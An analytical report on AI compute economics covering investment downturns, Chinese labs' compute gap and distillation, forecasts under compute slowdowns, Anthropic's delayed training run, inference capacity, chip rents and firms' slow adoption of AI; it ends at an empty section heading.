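If investment fell sharply, the chips already in data centres would keep working. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and only $0.9 billion a year to operate. An owner who could earn $2 billion a year from it would regret having built it but would still keep it running. If the owner went bankrupt, creditors could sell it for much less than it cost to build, and the buyer could charge lower prices.

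The total stock of compute could even keep growing, because companies would be adding new chips to the old ones. If the stock grew 2.6-fold in the year before the fall, each dollar continues to buy 30% more compute every year, and no chips wear out, the stock would grow as follows.

| Capital expenditure | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays level | 1.8-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold |
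| Falls by half, then stays level | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Falls by 90%, then stays level | 1.08-fold | 1.10-fold | 1.11-fold |

These figures could be too low if chipmakers cut prices to fill idle factories. They could be too high if chipmakers postponed new factories or if many older chips failed.

Existing models would also remain useful. According to You and Bye, revenue would probably keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because many businesses have yet to adopt them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. A laboratory in that position could cut research and use more of its chips to serve customers, if there were enough demand.

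Anthropic's compute contracts would be harder to cut. At the end of June, it had promised to buy at least $265.6 billion of compute, and it has since signed about $245 billion of new minimum commitments. If it couldn't pay, suppliers and lenders would take much of the loss, and the chips would probably go to another user.

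## What happens to progress when computing power is short

No one has seen what a general shortage of compute would do to AI progress, because the world's supply has kept growing. But some laboratories have far less compute than their competitors. The best-known examples are in China, where American export controls limit the chips that companies can buy.

### How Chinese laboratories keep up

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet the best Chinese models have stayed within a year of the best American ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the gap at six to 12 months, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Evaluations over the past year have consistently found Chinese models behind, but people keep describing China as "catching up",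 as Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

Some measures make the gap between American and Chinese models look smaller than it is. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a 2.7% difference on Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. In March 2026 the leading American model had 1,503 points and the leading Chinese model had 1,464. A 39-point lead means that voters prefer the stronger model about 56% of the time. They prefer GPT-5 to its cheaper version, GPT-5 mini, by the same margin, although GPT-5 mini does much worse on some tests.

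Whether better methods can make up for a lack of chips depends on which laboratories benefit from them. If one laboratory has 100 units of compute and another has 10, a method that triples both laboratories' efficiency gives them 300 and 30 units of effective compute, so the gap is still tenfold. If only the smaller laboratory benefits, the gap shrinks to 3.3-fold. Epoch AI therefore asks whether each possible shortcut helps compute-poor laboratories much more than compute-rich ones.

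Small laboratories probably don't have an advantage in inventing better methods. DeepSeek has produced important ones, including MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A small laboratory can also take more risks, because a failed training run costs it less. But large laboratories can test more ideas and pay more for talent. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google used a lot of compute to develop modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

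Laboratories short of computing power can make progress by copying other laboratories' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, one of these models, took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, about a tenth of its speculative estimate for o1.

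However, large laboratories also read the papers that small ones publish, and researchers move between them in both directions. If a laboratory copying the leader needs three months for its training run, the leader has three more months to improve. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them the cost of finding out what works.

### Distillation as a substitute for compute

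In distillation, a laboratory sends a stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This helps followers more than the leader, because the leader has no stronger model to train on.

Distillation also takes surprisingly little data. Developers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused the Chinese laboratories MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models.

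The savings depend on which abilities the smaller model has to keep. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models in several sizes. The table gives their scores on AIME (a difficult mathematics contest), MATH (mostly easier problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
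| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 keeps most of R1's score on MATH but scores nearly two-thirds lower than R1 on AIME. On GPQA, where guessing earns 25%, it retains little of R1's knowledge. Judged by MATH alone, distillation would seem to save an enormous amount of compute.

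Broader comparisons suggest a smaller benefit from distillation. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so it accounts for at most that sixfold saving. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it, but calls its evidence weak.

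The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reached a similar result with a different method. It estimated that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, which by itself would imply a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about 6.5 months, and Heffernan reports that the institute credits distillation with closing roughly half of the expected gap.

The report's earlier figures allow a rough check. A sixteenfold difference in compute is four doublings, which corresponds to about 18 ECI points, or 13.5 months of progress for a frontier that advances 16 points a year. Half that lead corresponds to two doublings, so Chinese laboratories perform as if they had about four times their actual compute, which fits Epoch AI's "several-fold". But the gap in benchmark scores can't show how much of the gain came from distillation rather than copied methods or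 good engineering.

Distillation also depends on access to a better model. Frontier laboratories could keep their strongest models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers. Followers would still have to build their own practice environments for reinforcement learning. If a compute shortage slowed the leading laboratories too, followers would have fewer advances to copy. The Chinese experience is good evidence about a laboratory that falls behind in compute, but it probably makes a worldwide shortage look less damaging than it would be.

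### Export controls and the supply of chips in China

When two sides' compute grows at the same rate, the side with less compute lags by a roughly constant amount. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese compute had probably changed little, which would explain why the gap in capabilities had also been fairly stable.

ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports the Institute for Progress's forecast that the compute available to China will grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. That is 1.9-fold growth, whereas the world's stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If training compute grew at these two rates, China's lag would increase by about 2 ECI points, or six weeks, each year.

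Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much the quality of chips matters. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment. Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite images and inferred the site's power from how much heat that equipment could remove. It used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

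China's Horinger site has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. It uses about 18% as much power, so it gets roughly 40% as much computing from each watt. China can build power plants quickly, but with chips like Horinger's it would need two and a half times as much electricity to match an American site. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when Colossus 2 will probably have grown too.

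A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese memory makers expand. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, these forecasts imply that Nvidia's total output of computing power will be about 220 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

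Chinese chips also have less reliable software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

China can get computing power by renting chips in other countries. According to ServerNews, this should provide 2.8 million of China's 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, up from 1 million in 2026. That increase would account for more than 40% of the growth in China's compute.

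The United States has now restricted this route. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule may be hard to enforce. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how Chinese companies use rented compute unless cloud providers have to identify their customers.

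Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release still brought as much improvement, the company would progress at half its current rate, and a laboratory that had kept pace with the frontier would fall six months further behind each year. But a complete loss of access is the worst case, and Moonshot could respond with smaller models, more distillation or Chinese chips.

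China might also be able to buy American chips. Since January 2026, the United States has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China under certain conditions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so 3 million of them would equal roughly two-thirds of all the compute available to China in 2026. A change in export policy could therefore add more computing power than years of Chinese investment in chipmaking.

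### A forecast of slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates what happens when the leaders themselves run short of compute. It combines two relationships: an AI model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency improves according to the Jones model, with experimental compute as the only research input.

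When experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. The time horizon then grows at the rate

*g*(horizon) = ε × [*g*(training compute) + (λ/β) × *g*(experimental compute)]

where each *g* is a growth rate on a logarithmic scale, and ε is the percentage increase in the time horizon from one percent more training compute. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate *g*, the formula becomes ε × (1 + λ/β) × *g*. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454, and they take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. The time horizon should therefore grow about 0.9 times as fast as compute.

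From 2019 to 2025, AI time horizons (the length of tasks that models can complete) doubled about every seven months. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, compute would take twice as long to double. If time horizons slowed in proportion, they would double about every 14 months.

In this model, the same slowdown also makes efficiency improve more slowly, since laboratories run fewer additional experiments. Yearly progress therefore falls by half, from 16 ECI points to about 8. It would fall only to 11.5 if efficiency kept tripling every year. If compute stopped growing altogether, efficiency gains would gradually fade too.

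Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members use similar methods but different amounts of compute. If ε is constant, every tenfold increase in compute should multiply the time horizon by the same factor. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after adjusting for how each model divided its compute between model size and training data. However, gains seemed to level off among the largest models, and the test covered only two families.

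The forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. These implied that the company's compute would grow at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
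| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. Suppose the doubling time rises from seven to 14 months at the start of 2028. A milestone two doublings away then would arrive 14 months late, and one six doublings away would arrive 42 months late. The last row of the table also shows how sensitive the forecast is to the levelling-off in the test data.

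The model's most disputable assumption is that labour doesn't limit research. Including human researchers changes the result little. If staff numbers keep growing at their recent rate, halving compute growth reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The model also rules out a software intelligence explosion, and Whitfill and colleagues state that their forecast would stop being accurate once one began.

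Events since then have cast doubt on that assumption. METR attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to help from AI. If that is right, progress isn't strictly proportional to compute growth, although faster growth in experimental or inference compute may also have contributed to the speed-up. The AI Futures Project expects companies to automate AI research in 2027, before the slowdown in this forecast would begin. The delays in the table are therefore most plausible if AI agents continue to assist researchers without replacing them.

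### Algorithms that need large amounts of compute

A shortage of compute could also reduce the value of better algorithms. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the transformer and one other invention account for most of the efficiency gains up to 2023, and both help most in large training runs.

To measure this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design, with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They compared how much compute each design needed to reach the same prediction error. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one. Extending these trends to 2017 compute budgets gives the transformer an advantage of about 77-fold. At 2023 budgets, even an early transformer would have a 352-fold advantage.

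Other improvements, such as better activation functions (simple operations inside a network) and ways to keep training stable, each helped about the same amount at every scale tested. The gains from different changes also overlapped. In small models, combining all the changes the team tested, including the switch to transformers, produced a 7.9-fold improvement, compared with the 21.7-fold improvement predicted by multiplying their individual gains.

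Gundlach and colleagues combined their results with estimates from other studies and put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 3,360-fold for large training runs (about 2.1-fold a year) and less than 100-fold for small ones (at most 1.5-fold a year). A laboratory that never increased its compute would have gained far less from the same decade of research.

Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated total progress at 22,000-fold and credited the transformer with only about a fifth of the gains on a logarithmic scale. In the newer study, the transformer's share is 72%. Ho and colleagues had warned that their figure for the transformer might be too low, because it also made it easier to use more compute productively.

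The new figures depend on a very long extrapolation, from tiny models to training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 operations. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers, and LSTMs might scale better if they received similar work. The main result held when the team varied the measured difference in scaling by 25% in either direction. But the team didn't test improvements in data, and its study covers only the period before reasoning models appeared.

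Cunningham and colleagues represent this dependence on scale with an extreme formula, min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. The table compares this formula with the usual assumption that capability equals *A* × *T*, to show what the dependence could mean for a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips.

| Starting from *A* = *T* = 10 | *A* × *T* | min(*A*, *T*) × *T* |
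|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 100 |
| Algorithms ten times better | 1,000 | 100 |
| Ten times as much compute | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Under the second formula, if AI agents produced a burst of better algorithms during a chip shortage, there would be no further progress until more chips arrived. The laboratory would then catch up very quickly. With *A* already at 100, raising *T* from 10 to 100 increases capability a hundredfold.

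A shortage would also make such algorithms harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method with large benefits at scale may look unimpressive in a small test, or even make a small model worse. A laboratory that could run only small tests might discard it.

However, Cunningham and colleagues argue that a laboratory with fixed compute would look for ways to get more from small runs, since it would have no reason to look for algorithms it couldn't use. Academic researchers already do this to some extent. DeepSeek's memory-saving and cheaper training methods suggest that companies short of chips do too. This kind of research has helped Chinese laboratories stay competitive, but nobody knows how far it would have taken them without distillation and copied ideas.

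### Anthropic's postponed training run

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted more time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment with human values. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and that he might extend the delay if safety and security hadn't improved enough by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

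Outsiders have to take the dates on trust because, as Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* notes, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. The post adds that Anthropic's October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The author accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

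The delay may have little effect on how soon dangerous capabilities arrive. The AI Futures Project modelled it and found a median effect of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

Research continues when a company postpones a training run. Anthropic postponed a training run but kept its chips, so it can use them for experiments, agents or customers. Final training runs took only about 10 to 23% of research compute at the three companies with published estimates. If efficiency triples every year, a run that starts six weeks later can also use methods that are about 13% more efficient.

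If Anthropic postpones a training run by six weeks, it mostly loses the new model's help with research during that time. If the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one does, the 42-day delay would set research back by about two and a half days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same delay would set research back by 42 days at the old pace, or three weeks at the new one. Postponing a training run will therefore matter more if each new model speeds up research by a larger amount.

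Mathur reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it moved earlier. That is probably about 5% of its technical staff. If labour's share in the Cobb-Douglas formula is one-third, losing 5% of researchers reduces research effort by less than 2%, although the loss could be larger because the group includes some senior team leaders.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. This is compatible with a delay of a few days in dangerous capabilities, because a company can lose much of its lead over a rival while the field as a whole barely slows. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost a large part of its several-month lead by holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June.

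A rule that makes companies wait before using a new model to improve later ones could have a larger effect. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait for each new frontier model, and Amodei wants a law that requires all frontier laboratories to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland's median estimates assume that companies apply the rule to every new model.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
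|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period has more effect than a single postponed run because it keeps researchers working with an older model in every generation, not just once. The estimates are very uncertain, and they come from the group whose model had implied that the speed-up at Anthropic was very unlikely. Still, the difference between days and months is large enough to be informative.

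Lifland's group would prefer a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. The cap would limit experiments and agents as well as final training runs, so a company couldn't keep up its pace by moving chips between them.

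## Limits on putting AI to use

A cap on research compute would leave more chips for customers, who in 2026 wanted more than the laboratories could supply. A laboratory can copy a finished model almost for free, but each copy needs chips while someone is using it. Customers also need time to fit a model into their work, so even a very capable model can spread slowly.

### How users and agents occupy chips

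When a user sends a request, the chips first process all of it at once, which is mostly calculation. They then generate the answer one token at a time. For each token, they have to read the model from memory, along with stored results from the conversation so far. One reading of the model can serve many users, but each user has their own stored results.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the output of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6. The model takes up 500 gigabytes of memory, and each user with about 8,500 tokens of conversation adds about 0.28 gigabytes. In theory, the rack's total output keeps rising until it has about 870 such users at once. Beyond that, the chips' calculation speed is the limit, and doubling the number of users halves each user's speed. With 25,000 tokens of context, which is typical of coding agents, the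 rack reaches this point at about 130 users.

An engineer running ten agents counts as ten of these users, and some agents have much longer contexts. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025, the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of all AI compute, could generate 20 billion tokens a second with requests of 8,000 tokens. Requests 16 times as long, at 128,000 tokens, would cut that to 500 million, a 40-fold drop.

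### Why capacity for agents grew faster than compute

The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its peak computing power grew only 2.6-fold, Li of Epoch AI reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Li measured capacity with an index of how many agent requests a chip can handle at once, where each request has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new ones. This kind of work depends on a chip's memory size, memory speed and links to other chips, as well as its peak speed.

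Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, are much better at running agents than older chips. One GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of an H200, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). By mid-2026 Blackwell chips provided half of the world's peak computing power but 73% of its agent capacity. Per unit of peak computing power, they could run 2.7 times as many agents as other chips.

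The estimate of 4.6-fold growth has a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, but this range covers only uncertainty about which chips companies bought. The index also does not account for software. In a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half of its calculated output. If older chips come closer to theirs, true growth was lower than 4.6-fold.

Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and total capacity can't keep growing at a faster rate than the additions to it. Nvidia's next upgrade, from the GB300 to Rubin, should bring a 2.2-fold gain per chip, down from an earlier eightfold gain.

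Demand seems to be growing faster still. Both Google's count of the tokens it processes and an estimate for all providers have risen about tenfold a year. But the companies processed these tokens, so they must have found the capacity, for example by using smaller models and better software. Token counts also overstate the load on chips. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, more than 85% of agents' tokens are context that the model has already processed, according to Inc. Russia. These tokens take up memory but need much less calculation than new ones.

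### Rents, prices and rationing

The rent for a given chip model is a good measure of scarcity because the product stays the same. Rents normally fall as better chips arrive, but SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Chips available without a long contract had sold out, and customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September.

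SemiAnalysis also explains that advertised prices can hide a shortage because providers of short-term rentals tend to set a price and leave it for months. When demand surges, their machines fill up before the price rises.

Rents kept rising, and by October H200s cost 160% more to rent than in January, B200s 120% more and H100s 35% more, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having more memory, so its larger increase may reflect how much memory agents use. In November, Nvidia said that some customers were renewing H100 and H200 rentals at up to twice the original rate.

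Most of these figures come from companies that benefit from high rents or from the belief that they will last. Nvidia sells the chips, SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which published the October figures, has invested in OpenRouter. Still, the figures all show rents moving in the same direction, and providers expect the trend to continue. The cloud company Nebius expects to sell all the capacity it will open in 2027, as Ko reports in *"AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*.

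Yet the price of tokens fell by nearly 60% between May and November, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). If a company's chip rent rises by 60% while its price per token falls by 60%, it needs four times as many tokens from each hour of chip time to keep the same margin. Newer chips and more efficient models make that possible. The average price can also fall because customers switch to cheaper models, even if the best ones get more expensive.

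Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that the best AI models are getting more expensive for people who rely on agents. Its author pays Anthropic and OpenAI $200 a month each, while $20 a month used to buy nearly the best AI available. He expects today's abilities to cost $20 a month within a year, but by then he will want newer ones.

Laboratories have also limited use directly. In spring 2026 Anthropic lowered its quotas at busy times and rewarded customers for working at quieter ones. It also had frequent outages. Second Thoughts adds that on at least three occasions, botched attempts to free up computing capacity made Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, less capable, once for more than a month. A company can also hold back a product that would need too many chips. The investor Tomasz Tunguz says OpenAI cancelled some products because of the shortage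 (Tunguz, 2026, *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*), though OpenAI may have had other reasons.

### Serving customers or running research

A laboratory that is short of chips has to choose between serving customers and doing research. OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Customers' use of agents has since made it more expensive to put research first.

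Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much revenue a laboratory gives up by using compute for research instead of customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned nearly $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. At that rate, moving a tenth of its research and internal compute to customers would have brought in about $4 billion more. The true figure is probably lower, because additional customers may pay less than the average one. Still, a laboratory has to expect a lot from its research to give up so much revenue, and one that stopped improving its models could quickly lose customers to a rival.

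Serving customers doesn't always compete with training and research for the same chips. SemiAnalysis says the newest systems are best for serving large models to customers, while older H100s can offer the best value for training. A laboratory can also run experiments at night on chips that customers use by day. Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's models from their own machines. Epoch AI guesses that these machines add about 25% to the compute OpenAI controls, but OpenAI can't use them for research.

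Agents that help with research make the competition more direct, because they need the same kind of hardware as customers' agents. The chips that run OpenAI's research agents, for example, could have served paying users.

### What a firm needs besides a model

A firm can buy a subscription in minutes, but it can take years to put a model to use in its main work. Suppose an insurer wants an agent to settle claims. Engineers have to connect the model to the claims system, restrict what it can read and change, and log what it does. The data may be in scanned letters, or in several databases with conflicting records. Managers must decide which payments the agent may approve and who is responsible for its mistakes.

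AI agents can write much of the connecting code, so this engineering should get cheaper. But someone still has to know how the insurer's old systems behave and which exceptions its staff handle from memory. Outside engineers take time to learn this, and the firm's own engineers may have little experience with agents.

As in AI research, the steps that agents can't speed up limit the gain. If an insurance claim takes one day of reading and writing and nine days of waiting for documents and approvals, an agent that reads and writes instantly only cuts the total from ten days to nine. To save more time, the insurer has to change how it approves claims.

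Someone also has to check the results. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, according to its *Our latest work*. Programmers can catch many errors by running tests, which helps explain why software firms have adopted agents so quickly. An insurer can't test a claims decision that way, and may not learn of a mistake until a customer complains.

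Most firms have made few of these changes. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives, mostly finance chiefs, and found that firms' use of AI was widespread but shallow, consisting mainly of subscriptions.

### The productivity J-curve

Economists have seen new technology spread without an obvious payoff before. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, as Fortune recalls. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later offered an explanation they called the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a major technology spends staff time on new processes, training and software. Accountants count that time as a cost but don't count most of what it produces as output, so measured productivity falls at first. It rises later, when the firm benefits from work it has already paid for.

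A hypothetical firm with 100 employees assigns six of them to redesign its work around AI. In the second year, the half-finished systems make everyone else 4% more productive. In the third year, the finished systems make them 10% more productive and need only one person to maintain.

| Year | Employees doing ordinary work | Output of each | Total output (100 before the project) |
|---|---|---|---|
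| First | 94 | 1.00 | 94 |
| Second | 94 | 1.04 | 98 |
| Third | 99 | 1.10 | 109 |

Someone who looked at the firm's results after two years would conclude that AI had made it less productive.

### What firms reported

*Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, is the largest recent survey of firms. It covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of the firms, 69% used AI. But 89% reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment, according to People Matters.

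The executives expected AI to have a larger effect over the next three years. On average, they predicted that it would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and reduce employment by 0.7%. That productivity gain is still only about half a percent a year. Employees instead expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

A simpler explanation is that people weren't using AI much, though the J-curve could explain part of this. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but their average was 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what an executive got done in that time, the gain over a 40-hour week would be less than 4%. Other staff may have used it more, but a firm could easily overlook a gain of that size.

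Baslandze and colleagues also found that executives perceived larger productivity gains than showed up in revenue, and thought this was probably because revenue was lagging. But the typical firm had added little capital, unlike in earlier waves of technology. If most firms have only bought subscriptions, they haven't yet made the large investments that come before the gains in a J-curve. They could be making less visible investments, since most accounts don't count staff time spent reorganising work as capital.

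Yotzov and colleagues' survey also ended just before agents came into heavy use. On OpenRouter, agents first used more tokens than people did in February 2026, and their use has since grown 14-fold. The survey is good evidence that chatbots changed little at most firms by the end of 2025, but weak evidence about what agents will do.

### Whether chips or organisations are the limit

Both compute and organisations limit how much AI is used. If organisations were the only limit, chips would stand idle and the price of renting them would fall. But firms don't use all the AI they could get, as they would if only compute held them back. Most executives use it for less than two hours a week, and price doesn't explain this, because a subscription costs far less than an executive's time.

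Both limits seem real, but they affect different users. A few heavy users create most of the pressure on chips. Some engineers at Apple may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. These firms have the engineers to connect agents to their systems, and much of their work is code. At other firms, most of the delay is internal. Jeff Groom, an engineering director at Acre Security, said in TechTarget's *Is the AI memory shortage stifling enterprise adoption?* that the memory shortage alone was unlikely to slow firms' adoption of AI. He expects cloud companies to pass the shortage on to customers through higher prices, usage caps and slower service.

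A shortage of chips may leave an ordinary firm using last year's best model instead of this year's. That matters little if the firm hasn't yet reorganised its work around either model, but it matters more for a start-up that competes by using the newest agents.

Slow adoption also keeps the chip shortage from getting worse. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees each generated about a million tokens a day. If 300 million office workers did the same, they would generate about 3.5 billion tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of context, that would take more than half the capacity of the world's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025. With 128,000 tokens, it would take seven times their capacity.

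## Whether fast progress in one subfield carries over to others

Much office work consists of text and code, which AI models handle best. A warehouse or taxi company needs machines that can see and move, so its gains from better language models depend on how much that progress carries over to vision and robotics.

Progress in one subfield can carry over to another in four ways. Researchers can apply a method from one subfield to the data of another. They can adapt a model that someone else trained, which saves most of the training. They can use chips and software that other subfields paid to develop. They can also change subfields and bring skills that nobody has written down. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, spread in all four ways.

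### From translation to robot control

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a better way to translate English into German and French. Most earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer processes all the words together and uses attention to learn how much each one should affect the others. Nothing in that calculation is specific to language. Transformers also run well on graphics chips, which Nvidia first developed for video games. The team trained its best model on eight of these chips in three and a half days.

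In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues cut pictures into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and gave them to a transformer as if each square were a word. One of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, had helped invent the transformer three years earlier. The method hardly changed, but it needed far more data than older vision networks, which have a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. A transformer has to learn this from examples. It did slightly worse than the older networks after training on 1.3 million pictures, but better after training on about 300 million.

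DeepMind's protein system, AlphaFold 2, required much more new work. Its developers kept the attention mechanism and used the same kind of Google chips as the company's language models, but they added a lot of biology and geometry. The system compares a protein with its relatives in other species, because parts that touch tend to change together during evolution. It also records how each pair of parts relates, and adjusts these records three at a time so that the distances among three parts can form a triangle. The team trained it on about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured since the 1970s, and text could not have replaced those measurements.

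Robot control gained most from ready-made models. In 2023, Google DeepMind built a system called RT-2 by training a model that could already answer questions about pictures to produce robot movements as strings of numbers. Epoch AI's data on robot manipulation suggest that most of RT-2's compute went into its language and vision components, which included a large vision transformer.

DeepMind trained RT-2 on internet data but still had to add about 130,000 robot demonstrations, which it had collected with 13 robots over 17 months. RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time on unfamiliar objects and settings, compared with 32% for its predecessor. It could pick out a toy dinosaur when asked for an extinct animal, which no demonstration had taught it to do, but it learned no new movements from the internet.

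Several of RT-2's developers later founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence, and pretrained models are now the usual starting point in robotics. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks uses one. It cites a Toyota Research Institute test that compared an adapted pretrained model with models that each learned a single task. In 1,800 attempts with real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the pretrained model did at least as well on nearly every task, though it still needed training data for each one.

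### Sutton's argument for general methods

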